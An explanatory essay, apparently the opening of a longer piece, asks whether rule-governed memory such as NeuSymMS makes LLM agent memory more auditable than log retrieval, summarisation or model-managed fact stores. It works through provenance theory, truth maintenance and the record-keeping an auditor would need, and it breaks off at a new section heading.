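# Whether Symbolic Lifecycle Rules Make LLM Agent Memory More Auditable than Log Retrieval or Summarisation

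## How LLM agents keep memory, and the claim made for rules

Agent memory is information that an AI agent keeps outside its model's weights and reuses in later sessions. An agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM). The model takes in text and produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that output into actions, such as running code or sending an email. The weights are numbers set during training, and they do not change between conversations. So anything the model should take into account has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process in one call. Nothing carries over to the next session unless another part of the system saves it.

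Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, give the example of a user who says in one session that she is a vegetarian who avoids dairy, then asks for dinner ideas in another and is offered chicken. They argue that longer context windows only delay the problem, because months of conversation outgrow any window and because models use a remark about diet less reliably when it can be surrounded by hours of talk about programming. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, adds that a long window offers no way to delete something on request or to control who may see it. Du also reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, replacing an active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

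*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can have a good search tool and a long context window and still lack reliable memory, because memory also requires deciding what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. An auditor would want to check these decisions.

Every memory system has a write path, the steps that change the memory, and a read path, the steps that bring part of it into the model's context. Du puts the cycle into two equations:

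*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message. The read path R selects the part of the memory *M* that seems relevant to it. The model π uses the input, that selection and the current goals *g* to produce an action *a*. The write path U then computes the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, any feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. One bad write can spoil many later steps, because what U writes affects the agent's next actions, which in turn affect what U writes next.

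### Five kinds of memory

Log retrieval has the simplest write path. The system keeps an event log, the time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results as they occurred, and only appends to it. The read path searches the log and puts matching passages into the context. Anthropic's assistant Claude offers log retrieval among other kinds of memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can ask Claude to search their past conversations, the search appears in the chat as a tool call, and citations link back to the original chats.

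An embedding index is one way to search memory. A neural network converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The index converts the query in the same way and ranks the stored texts by closeness, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Designers use embedding indexes to search summaries and lists of facts as well as raw transcripts, so an index can also be a component of other kinds of memory. A known weakness is that closeness in meaning does not show which of two texts is still true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store containing both "the service runs on port 8000" and, from after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". The two sentences have nearly identical vectors, and a question about the port retrieves both. The paper also tested whether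 similarity could distinguish contradictions from duplicates, and no cut-off reached a precision above 0.67.

Summary memory replaces the record of earlier interactions with a condensed account, which a model writes and then rewrites as more interactions arrive. ChatGPT now works largely this way. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations and revises the result over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went. This method is prone to what Du calls summarisation drift, in which each round of compression drops details that came up rarely, even though such details can matter a great deal. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. Users may see even less than the system retains, since OpenAI's *Memory in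 ChatGPT* describes the summary page as a high-level view that may leave out details the system can draw on.

A model-managed fact store instead keeps a list of short facts that a language model edits. Mem0, a widely used open-source library, is the usual example. In the design that Chhikara and colleagues published in 2025, an extractor (a language-model step that turns conversation into candidate facts) reads each new pair of messages. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar stored facts and shows them to a model, which picks one of four operations: ADD the new fact, UPDATE an old one, DELETE an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. In April 2026 the company switched to a version that only adds facts and ranks the current fact above the outdated one at retrieval. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting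 had sometimes erased key information and that deletions had removed facts that mattered later. Mem0's score on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with that release, but the release also changed the search method, so the gain can't be attributed to add-only writing alone.

A rule-governed fact store also begins with a language model that extracts facts, but it then holds them in a fixed structure and uses written lifecycle rules, each pairing a condition with an action, to determine which facts to keep, replace, promote or expire. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a system of this kind that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and runs its rules in CLIPS, an expert-system tool from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Under one of its central rules, supersession, the system retracts a stored fact when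 a new one has the same subject and relation but a different value, and stores the new fact instead. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists the advantages of managing memory by rule as speed, predictability and low cost, since it needs no further model calls. Du agrees that hard-coded rules are predictable and easy to debug, but adds that they do not take context into account. For example, a rule that keeps only the latest employer would remove the Meta job from the record of someone who starts consulting for Google while staying at Meta.

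### One change of employer

Suppose a user tells her agent in March 2026 that she works at Meta, and in June that she now works at Google. The table shows what each memory holds in July, and includes both versions of Mem0 because their contents differ.

| Kind of memory | What it holds in July |
|---|---|
| Log retrieval | Both messages, word for word, with their dates |
| Embedding index | Both messages, each beside its vector, with no mark on either as out of date |
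| Summary memory | A sentence in a longer text: perhaps "She moved from Meta to Google in June", perhaps only "She works at Google" |
| Model-managed fact store (Mem0, 2025) | "Works at Google", if the model chose the right operations; the Meta entry has gone or has new wording |
| Model-managed fact store (Mem0, 2026) | "Works at Meta" and "Works at Google", both with information about time |
| Rule-governed fact store (NeuSymMS) | *user works_at Google*, active; *user works_at Meta*, inactive |

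The 2026 Mem0 entry follows an example in the company's documentation, which says that the system preserves both facts when a user moves from New York to San Francisco. The NeuSymMS entry resembles a worked example in the paper, in which a new job at Google replaces a stored job at Meta. The NeuSymMS entry holds only if the extractor used the same relation name in March and June, because the rule compares names.

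If both values are kept without a status, the July answer depends on how the user words her request. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, traced a similar case in the memory system LightMem, involving a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model correctly answered that the user had moved. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, as if the user still lived there, the system ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best memory about Austin tenth. A July request for lunch places near the Meta office could go wrong in the same way.

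The model-managed entries are uncertain for a different reason: their content varies with the model that manages them. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests whether memory systems return current or superseded values, ran one library (neither Mem0 nor the graph-based Graphiti) with two different models. The memory retrieved for a query averaged 59 characters with the smaller model and 332 with the other, glm-4.6, which had merged successive values into a running biography, such as a racing career that lists Honda, Yamaha, Ducati and Yamaha again with their years. The retrieved entry had the right identifier for 80% of queries, but its text gave the current value cleanly for only 14.7% and was hedged for 72%. A model like that might write the July entry as "Career: Meta (to June 2026), Google", which a reader could understand but nobody could have predicted from the library's design. Fixed rules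 should remove this sort of variation from the update step, which is the best reason for taking the claim about rules seriously.

### The claim, and what it needs

Sultan and colleagues argue that their architecture offers "a practical path to trustworthy, auditable memory for production agentic systems", and they contrast it with log retrieval, summarisation, and key-value or knowledge-graph storage. They say that systems that search transcripts treat them as immutable documents and cannot revise a belief when the user's situation changes. Summaries blend facts together, which makes individual facts hard to update or retract. They say that all three families still have important gaps in handling contradictions, change over time and auditable updates.

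Their "key-value" family includes the model-managed fact store, since *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes Mem0 as keeping its facts in flat key-value entries. Sultan and colleagues fault earlier work on structured knowledge for not showing how to extract and maintain facts automatically as conversations go on, but Mem0 was already doing that in 2025, using a model to choose the operations. NeuSymMS and the older Mem0 both use a model to extract short facts, and both retire facts that new ones contradict. The comparison is therefore mainly between using written rules, as NeuSymMS does, and using a model to choose what happens to stored facts.

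"Auditable" can mean several things, and the paper does not define it. For the claim to hold in a sense that would satisfy someone investigating an agent's conduct, five premises have to be true:

1. A person can read the stored facts.
2. Fixed rules make each change to those facts explainable.
3. Each fact leads back to a source, and the source supports it.
4. The stored state explains what the agent did.
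5. Log retrieval, summary memory and model-managed fact stores do worse on these points.

The paper describes features relevant to the first three. NeuSymMS stores facts in near-English and gives users a screen to view, search and edit them. Its rule engine produces traces, and each decision has a field for the reason. Each stored fact also has a field for source text, though such a field can contain a sentence that does not justify the fact.

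No argument is offered for the premise about the agent's conduct. NeuSymMS places a limited number of facts in the model's prompt, but its rules don't govern how the model uses them. Yet an audit will often begin with something the agent did. If the agent addresses the user's expense claim to Meta in July, the store does not explain the mistake, even if it correctly records Google and the full history of the change.

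Even if everything else in the argument for rules holds, they may not make memory more auditable than log retrieval does, because a dated transcript might serve an auditor just as well. Many of Sultan and colleagues' objections to log retrieval, such as that it is noisy and expensive and that nobody revises the log, are about keeping an agent up to date. An unrevised transcript may be a very good record of what a user said in March, even if it is a poor guide to where she works now.

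Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) make the same claim as NeuSymMS for a pattern they call Rule-Governed Memory, in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules. Their example is a student who prefers German in March, says in May that English is fine, and in June asks the system to forget a message. They argue that a model that keeps its own notes either keeps both values or overwrites one, and cannot identify which one applies or explain why. Under their rules, "Every remembered value has an utterance, a quote, a date and a history." They list the evidence for the pattern as "One demonstration run; no measurement yet."

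Sultan and colleagues also argue for the claim without reporting any measurement of it. They leave a full evaluation to future work, in which they intend to report task success, retrieval accuracy, consistency across sessions, latency, cost and throughput. None of these would show whether a person can reconstruct why a fact changed. The benchmarks they list may not distinguish the kinds of memory even on simpler questions. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately minimal memory that searches raw text and short notes and has no supersession step. It matched the best published systems, within statistical error, on a benchmark called BEAM and on a version of LongMemEval, one of the benchmarks that Sultan and colleagues plan to use. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot distinguish memory designs, because they score what a memory retrieves.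 A high score for NeuSymMS on LongMemEval would therefore be weak evidence that its rules aid recall, and no evidence that they make the memory easier to audit.

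## What it means for a memory to be auditable

Sultan and colleagues do not define "auditable", but definitions exist for agents as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often confuse. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, because the system keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of examining that evidence.

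These definitions cover everything an agent does, not just its memory. An auditor of memory might want any of five things, and a system can provide some without the others.

### Five properties

| Property | The auditor's question | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | What does the memory hold now? | A readable list of every item that the read path could put into the context |
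| Traceable | Where did this item come from, and what has happened to it since? | A provenance link to the particular message or tool result, plus each later change with its date, the old and new values, and the rule or model call responsible |
| Replayable | What did the memory hold on 10 June? | A state recomputed from retained records, ideally checked against a copy saved that day |
| Supported | Does the source justify this item? | A comparison of the item's full meaning with the source, including who it concerns, when it held and how certain it was |
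| Use attribution | Which items changed this answer? | Evidence that the answer would have been different without them |

Du's two equations make the differences more exact. Inspecting means reading the memory *M*ₜ. Tracing starts from one item *m* in *M*ₜ and finds the earlier input or observation that it came from, along with every run of the write path U that altered it. Replaying means starting from an empty memory and applying U to the saved inputs, in order, until the result is *M*ₜ. Support is a relation between *m* and its source, whatever U did in between. Use attribution compares what the agent did with what it would have done if *m* had been missing:

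π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ) against π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ \ {*m*}, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

One rerun proves little because a model's output usually varies somewhat at random, so the auditor has to compare many runs. A record that the Meta entry was in the prompt doesn't show that the entry affected the output.

Memory can be replayed even if a model writes it instead of rules. U can include a model call whose output varies between runs, provided the system saves that output. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes QuantHarness, a system that develops financial strategies with LLM agents and replays its decisions this way. It reruns the validation and the tests on past market data, but takes the judging model's proposal from the record. A model-managed fact store could do the same if it logged every operation its model chose.

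### Hard cases

Suppose the June message had been "My sister starts at Google this month", and the extractor stored *user works_at Google*. The entry would be inspectable because anyone can read it, and traceable because its provenance link leads to the right message, but it would be unsupported because the message is about the user's sister. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a subtler version, in which a model combines several supported facts into a stronger statement that the history never established. If the user had written that she works at Google but was lying, the entry would be supported but still false. None of the five properties guarantees truth. At best, an auditor can use them to determine what the agent had reason to store.

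A different problem is that a complete log can be too long to search. It holds every message and tool result, so it contains the answers about sources, but a person may never find them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) makes this complaint about tools that display every step of an agent's work, because reviewers must still work out which steps matter for a given conclusion.

*Reliable Before Profitable* tested an LLM auditor on 44 run records in three forms, with the same lookup budget for each. The auditor had to return the exact location of the requested evidence and a matching hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. When the files were arranged by stage of work and linked together, it recovered 100% of the evidence, and all 44 runs could be replayed. It recovered 43.2% when the same files were not arranged this way and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no run could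 be replayed in either form. Most of the gain therefore came from organisation rather than from extra files. The percentages won't carry over to people reading chat logs, since the auditor was a model and the files came from financial research. Still, "traceable" has to mean that a person can find the evidence in the time available, and anyone comparing logs with rule-governed stores should give the log a decent index.

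Fixed rules make each memory change explainable only if they are few enough, and close enough to ordinary concepts, for a person to follow. Imagine a store with 3,000 rules of differing priority, in which one new fact sets off 400 rule firings. The same inputs always produce the same memory, so the store can be replayed exactly, but an engineer who asks why the Meta entry expired has to read a 400-line trace.

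The last case is a genuine record of something that is no longer true. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides what an agent may still act on when it rejoins a team that has carried on without it. In the paper's example, an agent leaves with an itinerary that includes a room at the Sunrise Hotel. While it is away, the hotel cancels the reservation and a teammate books the Riverside instead. The old booking confirmation is still authentic, and its provenance link leads to a real message that fully justified the entry when the agent stored it. But the agent should no longer act on that entry, because the reservation has been cancelled.

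Xiong and colleagues therefore keep provenance apart from current applicability. They record where a statement came from, which later event invalidated it, and which need of the present task it serves. They call this last relation "support", which differs from the term's meaning in the table. An item must pass separate checks on authorisation, validity in time, relevance to the task, and provenance before the returning agent sees it. Because the checks are separate, the system can attach a specific reason to each rejection.

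So traceability requires links from the source to later events that affect it, as well as links back to the source. A system can easily record a forward link when a cancellation names the booking, but this is much harder when a change of destination makes a train recommendation useless and no later message mentions the train. TRACE uses a model to propose and check such connections, and Xiong and colleagues warn that it will miss some. Removing this step reduced accuracy on a test of implicit changes by 25.83 percentage points, from 52.33%. An entry such as "invalidated by the new destination" in the audit trail therefore records a model's judgement, even though the checks around it are fixed.

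### Gaining one property and losing another

Suppose a store holds three entries, each linked to a message: "Works at Meta" from March, "Interviewing at Google" from May, and "Works at Google" from June. During cleanup, a model rewrites them as "She left Meta for Google in June after interviewing in May", and the system deletes the originals. The memory is now easier to inspect because the whole story is in one sentence. It is harder to trace because, even with links to all three messages, a reader can't tell which message supports which words. Unless the system kept the old entries or the model's output, nobody can recompute what the store held in May. The new sentence may also be unsupported, since the user never said that she left Meta and could be consulting for Google on the side.

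An engineer could reverse this by discarding the sentence and keeping the raw messages. Each item would then be perfectly supported because it would be its own source, but a user who wanted to check her profile would have to read every message.

### Where-provenance and why-provenance

Database researchers worked out a good part of the theory of tracing 25 years ago. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Data Provenance*, use a table of three composers:

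| Name | Period | Born |
|---|---|---|
| J.S. Bach | baroque | 1685 |
| G.F. Handel | baroque | 1685 |
| W.A. Mozart | classical | 1756 |

A query asks for composers born before the average year of birth, which here is about 1709. It returns two rows:

| Name | Born |
|---|---|
| J.S. Bach | 1685 |
| G.F. Handel | 1685 |

The query copied the 1685 in the first row from the "Born" column of Bach's row, so that cell is its where-provenance. Handel's row also contains 1685, but that cell is not part of the where-provenance because the query did not copy the value from there.

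Someone might also ask why Bach is in the result at all, which is a question about why-provenance. Bach's own row can't fully explain this. Without Mozart, the average would be 1685, Bach would not have been born before it, and the result would be empty. Mozart's row helped to put Bach there even though the query copied nothing from it. (Buneman and colleagues listed aggregation, which includes averages, among the technical issues still to settle, so this is the idea of why-provenance and not their formal definition.)

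For simpler queries, *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) gives an exact account of why a record appears in the output. A witness is a set of input records sufficient to ensure that the record appears, and why-provenance is a particular collection of witnesses. In the paper's example, a travel agency appears in a list of boat-tour operators because of its own record together with the record of either of two boat tours, so it has two witnesses.

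Both ideas apply to the change of employer. The where-provenance of the word "Google" is its location in the June message. The Meta entry is inactive because of the March fact, the June fact and the supersession rule together, so a link to a single message would not explain its status. Witnesses also help with deletion. If the user mentions her Google job in June and again in July, either message alone justifies the fact, so erasing one still leaves a justification for it.

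The analogy weakens when a language model writes the memory. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar explain in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) that where-provenance connects data only to exact copies and does not follow it through other operations. An extractor that reads "I've just started at Google" and writes *user works_at Google* copies only the word "Google". The relation *works_at* is the model's interpretation, and where-provenance does not show whether the message supports it.

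### What the system has to record at the time

Cheney and colleagues distinguish two ways of obtaining provenance. The eager way attaches notes to the data as the system transforms it, which takes extra time and storage. The lazy way adds no work in advance, because provenance is worked out only when someone asks for it, using the source data, the output and the transformation. It fails once the source data has gone. Even when the sources survive, the lazy way is poorly suited to agent memory because it relies on analysing the transformation. A program can analyse a database query because the query has an exact meaning, but nobody can analyse a call to a language model in that way.

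Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They coded each work by the stages of memory it deals with, and a work can count under several. Retrieval appears in 269 works and writing in 200, but audit in only 88. The real proportion of works that deal with audit may be even lower, because many of the searches deliberately looked for work on governance. They describe the counts as rough estimates, not a census, though a second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed reasonably well with the first (0.82 on stages).

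They also call the existing work on audit shallow. Their main example is an interface that displays an agent's memories as objects, which a user can edit to see how the agent's later behaviour changes. The user can inspect a memory and roughly test whether the agent uses it, but can't see where it came from. For Ding and colleagues, auditing means reconstructing which records justified an action. To make this possible, the system has to save source links and a record of what the agent relied on as it writes memories and acts. Otherwise, an auditor can examine only the present contents and guess at the rest. According to the survey, the public controls in commercial assistants also let users view, edit or delete some memories, but rarely show how memories were derived from other memories.

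If the original conversations survive, an auditor can later search them for evidence that justifies a stored fact. Liu and Zhao do this in their audits, looking beyond the passages that the writing model cited. This kind of search can establish that the fact is supported but not its lineage, because three messages may mention Google and any of them could have prompted the entry. Running the extractor again would show what it might have done, which is weaker evidence than a record of the original run.

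Ding and colleagues point out that a ledger designed so that nobody can alter past entries cannot erase a user's data on request without breaking that guarantee. A system that erases the March message loses the source of the Meta entry, and perhaps the ability to replay anything that depended on it.

The most detailed statement of what to record comes from the Darwin Agent Team, whose *Mi-Memory* (2026) proposes an "audit contract" for assistants that work across phones, cars and homes. The contract has three requirements:

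- Every answer that depends on memory keeps links from the model's context back to stored items or original observations.
- When an answer fails, the trace shows the earliest stage at which the system lost the evidence.
- Any change to the memory policy comes with a hypothesis, a test under fixed conditions, a comparison with the old version, and a saved decision to accept or reject it.

Four kinds of record implement the contract. Evidence records hold the source, time, device and confidence. Diagnostic traces record the path of evidence from storage to the answer. Strategy files hold versioned settings, and gate records hold each decision and a rollback point.

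In the team's example, a parent driving a child to basketball asks the car whether there is anything to check first. A home camera has recorded the training bag by the door. If the assistant fails to mention the bag, an engineer should be able to tell whether the camera's observation never entered the memory, whether the search failed to retrieve it, or whether the model had it in context but didn't use it.

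Of the five properties, the contract is strongest on tracing. Its requirement about policy changes also helps with replay, because an auditor who applies July's rules to March's messages may get a state that never existed. The system therefore has to keep old versions of the rules too. The contract is weaker on support, because it requires a link to a source but does not require the source to justify the item. It also does not provide use attribution, since it records which evidence reached the model but not which evidence affected the output.

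### Accuracy and interpretability

The Darwin Agent Team calls answer accuracy "necessary but insufficient", because an answer can be correct even when the memory behind it is unsupported. In one test, for example, Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with a policy that gave the returning agent an empty memory. Using a Qwen model, the agent scored 96.38% with the empty memory and 94.32% with TRACE, even though TRACE had made 95.96% of the still-valid information available and the empty memory none.

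*MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in a test of five memory systems. Agents helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden attributes such as skills, experiences and preferences, and the experimenters then tried to reconstruct these attributes from what the agents had stored. The agents completed nearly every task, but so did an agent with no memory. Reconstruction scored only about 0.6 out of 1 when the reader saw the whole store, and lower when the reader saw only the top five results from the system's own search. An auditor who can only query a memory through the agent's search tool is therefore not really inspecting it. Even a perfect score would show only that the information was stored, not where it came from.

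Auditing a memory is also different from interpreting a model, because an audit relies on records outside the neural network, while interpretability research tries to explain outputs by the computations inside it. Nian and colleagues do not require an audit to recover internal states, and ask instead for records of actions such as tool calls, database queries and approvals. The part of an audit closest to interpretability is use attribution, but an auditor can test it from outside the network by removing an item from memory and running the agent again. Records can show which message the user sent in March, which even a complete understanding of the network would not reveal, but they cannot explain why the extractor confused the user with her sister.

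### Who is asking

Whether any of this is enough depends on the auditor and the question. Nian and colleagues define an agent's run as auditable relative to a particular set of policies and to thresholds that the deployer must choose. They also prove that if deciding a policy requires a field that none of the relevant records has, the policy is undecidable however many events the system logs. For example, if a rule lets an agent store someone's employer only when that person stated it, a log that omits who was speaking can't show compliance.

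A user correcting her profile mostly needs to inspect it. She wants to see the current entries in plain language, change them, and perhaps follow a link to the conversation behind any entry that surprises her. Surprises are likely, since Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the systems had created without the user's authorisation. She has little need to reconstruct what the memory store contained on an earlier date.

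An engineer tracing a fault needs that too, along with the version of the rules or model in use at the time and a trace of each stage. The engineer can tolerate technical formats and can usually rerun the system. Use attribution also matters, because correcting a stored fact won't help if the agent never relied on it.

An outside investigator may need all five properties, and must also consider that the company holding the records may have reason to change them, a problem the other two can often ignore. Nian and colleagues therefore rank records by how well they resist tampering. The lowest level is records that anyone with access can edit unnoticed. The next is logs that only allow additions, followed by logs in which each entry contains a hash that depends on the one before, and finally logs with digital signatures that a third party can check. In their tests, checking actions before execution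 and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit such protection.

The investigator must also be able to tell whether a gap in the records means that nothing happened or that an entry is missing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires records that make this distinction. If a memory log has no entries between 10 and 12 June, the user may have said nothing on those days, or someone may have removed the message in which she mentioned Google.

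## How lifecycle rules work in NeuSymMS, and what record they leave

Before the model answers each turn of a conversation, NeuSymMS's read path fetches facts about the user from a database and adds them to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every call to the model. After the answer, the write path uses a language model to look for new facts in the exchange. It then runs fixed rules on those facts and updates the database, with no further use of a language model. How much an auditor can learn from the rules depends on what they decide and how much of each decision the system records.

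### From a message to a candidate fact

A small model (gpt-4.1-mini is the paper's example) reads the user's messages and sometimes the agent's replies. It is prompted to act only as an extractor and return at most ten facts per turn. Each candidate fact has a subject, relation, value, scope and confidence score between 0 and 1. In an example from Sultan and colleagues, a user writes "I just moved to Toronto and started a new job at iVedh", and the extractor returns *user lives_in Toronto* with a confidence of 0.95 and *user works_at iVedha* with 0.9. The model assigns these scores itself, and the paper doesn't report how often facts scored at 0.9 are correct.

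The extractor also has to detect when something has ended. It marks such facts with relations like *no_longer_has*, *lost* or *stopped*, which later rules treat as instructions to remove something.

If the extraction model is unavailable, the system continues with an empty list of facts. This is sensible for a chat service, which should keep working when its memory fails. But an auditor who finds nothing stored from a conversation on 10 June can't tell whether the user mentioned nothing worth keeping or the extraction model was down.

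### How the rule engine reaches a decision

CLIPS holds a set of rules and a list of facts, which is its working memory. Each rule has patterns and an action. In an example from the CLIPS user's guide, a rule prints "Go" if one fact records that a robot is walking and another records that the sign at the crossing reads "walk". The rule can fire only when facts match both patterns. A rule that fires may add or remove facts, which may allow other rules to fire, and the engine continues until no rule has anything left to match. This is forward chaining, in which the engine starts from the data and works towards conclusions.

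For each request, NeuSymMS loads the user's active facts and the new candidate facts into CLIPS. Suppose the store holds *user works_at Meta* and the June message has produced *user works_at Google*. A classification rule matches the relation *works_at* and labels the candidate "personal". The supersession rule then matches the candidate and the stored Meta fact, and creates an "engine-decision" fact to retract the Meta fact and store the Google one. Ordinary code outside CLIPS applies the decisions to the database.

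An engine-decision has three fields: a number for the affected fact, an action, and a reason in text. Sultan and colleagues publish this template and the templates for stored and candidate facts, but describe the rules only in prose. None of the published templates has a field for the source message, so a rule written for these templates could not check a candidate fact against the words it came from.

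### Categories, scopes and conflicts

The rules assign each candidate to one of nine categories by matching patterns in its relation and value. The categories are personal, preference, task, relationship, skill, context, instruction, temporal and "other", which covers anything that fits none of the first eight. A model could also assign the categories, but it might categorise the same fact differently at different times.

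Each fact also has a scope. It can belong to the user, to one agent, or to a "flow", a workflow in which several agents work together. Only facts with user scope go into prompts. Sultan and colleagues want scoping to keep, for example, an employer named in someone else's résumé out of the user's profile. However, the extractor assigns the scope tags, and they mention safeguards against wrong tags without describing them.

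To detect a conflict, the system first checks whether two values name the same thing. It converts both to lower case, normalises punctuation and spaces, and computes a similarity score from their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The threshold for a match is 0.85.

In the Toronto example, the message has "iVedh" and the extracted fact has "iVedha", probably because of a typo in the paper. Whether the rule treats these as the same employer depends on the similarity formula, which Sultan and colleagues don't specify. One common formula divides the distance by the length of the longer string and gives a similarity of 0.83, so a system holding one spelling would treat the other as a new employer. Another divides by the combined length and gives 0.91, which makes them the same employer. Under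 either formula, "Springfield, IL" and "Springfield, MA" score above 0.85, so the rule would miss a user's move from Illinois to Massachusetts.

Fixed rules have the advantage that an engineer who found such an error could explain it completely, by hand if necessary, provided they knew which values the system compared. Nobody can fully explain why a model, on one occasion, treated the two Springfields as the same place.

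When two values do conflict, the outcome depends on the relation. For *works_at* and *lives_in*, which the system treats as single-valued, the latest value replaces the earlier one. For *speaks_language*, the system keeps every value, and a negation removes only the value it matches. Somebody has to decide in advance which relations are single-valued, and the paper gives only these three examples. If *has_pet* were treated as single-valued and a user with a cat mentioned a new dog, the system would replace the cat with the dog.

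### Promotion, expiry and the prompt

A filter first discards candidate facts with confidence below 0.3 and skips exact duplicates of active facts, before the other rules run. Personal, preference, instruction and skill facts that pass the filter go straight into long-term memory. Facts in the other categories normally start as short-term, with an access count of zero, and become long-term once the count reaches three. A background job deactivates short-term facts that are more than 24 hours old and still have a count of zero.

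Read literally, these settings leave a gap. A short-term fact with one or two accesses qualifies for neither promotion nor expiry, so "has a flight to Boston tomorrow" could stay active for years. (Elsewhere Sultan and colleagues write of a "low" count and a configurable time limit, so an administrator may be able to close the gap.)

The paper describes the access count as a sign of importance that comes from actual use, but it doesn't define an access. The read path takes active user-scoped facts, puts long-term ones first, then orders them by access count and recency, and stops at a cap, for which the paper suggests 30. It doesn't select facts by their relevance to the question. If every appearance in a prompt counts as an access, a new user's short-term facts would all become long-term after three turns, whether or not they affected any answer. If a user already had 30 long-term facts,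 no short-term fact would reach the prompt or gain an access that way, and the background job would deactivate all the short-term facts after a day.

An auditor could correctly explain either outcome by citing the rule, but that explanation would show more about how full the store was than about whether the fact mattered.

The prompt lists the selected facts under a heading, in short lines such as "[LT/personal] user works_at Google", where LT stands for long-term. The model gets no date, confidence score or source with them.

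### What a truth maintenance system records

Sultan and colleagues call their contradiction step truth maintenance, and cite Jon Doyle's system of 1979 and Johan de Kleer's of 1986 as its ancestors. A truth maintenance system, or TMS, works beside an inference engine and keeps track of the grounds for each conclusion. *Introduction to Truth Maintenance Systems*, a chapter from a textbook by Forbus and de Kleer, sets out the basic record, called a justification. It has three parts:

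- the consequent, which is the statement that the engine inferred
- the antecedents, which are the statements and rules it inferred this from
- the informant, a note that explains the inference in more detail

The TMS stores every justification permanently. In the simplest version, it labels a statement IN if a chain of justifications leads to it from premises and current assumptions, and OUT otherwise. A program can produce an explanation by tracing the chain backwards. In the chapter's example, where each "because" corresponds to a stored justification, Socrates died because he was mortal and drank poison. He was mortal because he was a man, and he drank poison because he held dissident beliefs under a conservative government.

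A program with a TMS can withdraw a fact only by defeating its justifications, which stay on file in case their antecedents become believable again. The chapter contrasts this with OPS5-style programs, which "frequently and arbitrarily retract facts". CLIPS took its syntax from OPS5, an older rule language, and the latest-value rule in NeuSymMS is much closer to the OPS5 style than to Doyle's.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let *M* be the assumption that the user's March message still applies, and *J* the assumption that her June message does. "Works at Meta" then has the label {*M*}, and "works at Google" has {*J*}. If a rule had inferred from "works at Meta" that she was covered by Meta's health plan, that conclusion would also have the label {*M*}. Once the two employers are identified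 as incompatible, the system records {*M*, *J*} as a "nogood", a combination it must not assume together. Both statements can stay in the database, and the labels show which conclusions depend on the March message.

NeuSymMS changes a flag on one row. If the extractor had stored *user has_insurance Meta health plan* in March, that fact would remain active after the June message, because it has a different relation and no field links it to the job.

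There are decent engineering reasons to leave out a full TMS. The chapter advises against one when rerunning the rules takes no more computation than looking up stored inferences, and Sultan and colleagues report that their classification rules run in microseconds. The chapter also warns that a program that often retracts facts will fill its database with justifications that no longer matter to it. Both reasons concern efficiency, though, and those old justifications are the part an auditor would find useful.

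CLIPS also has a modest built-in form of truth maintenance. CLIPS's *Logical Conditional Element* explains that a programmer can mark some of a rule's patterns as "logical", which makes the facts the rule creates depend on the facts that matched those patterns. In the manual's demonstration, two rules each support the same two facts, *g* and *h*. Removing a premise of one rule leaves both facts in place, because the other rule still supports them. The user then asserts *h* directly and removes a premise of the second rule. CLIPS automatically removes *g* but keeps *h*, because it was asserted directly.

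Sultan and colleagues do not mention using this feature, and it would not solve the auditor's problem by itself. The support links exist only inside the engine, and NeuSymMS reloads the user's facts from the database for each request. Facts loaded that way would presumably count as unconditionally supported, with no link to anything earlier.

### "My cat died"

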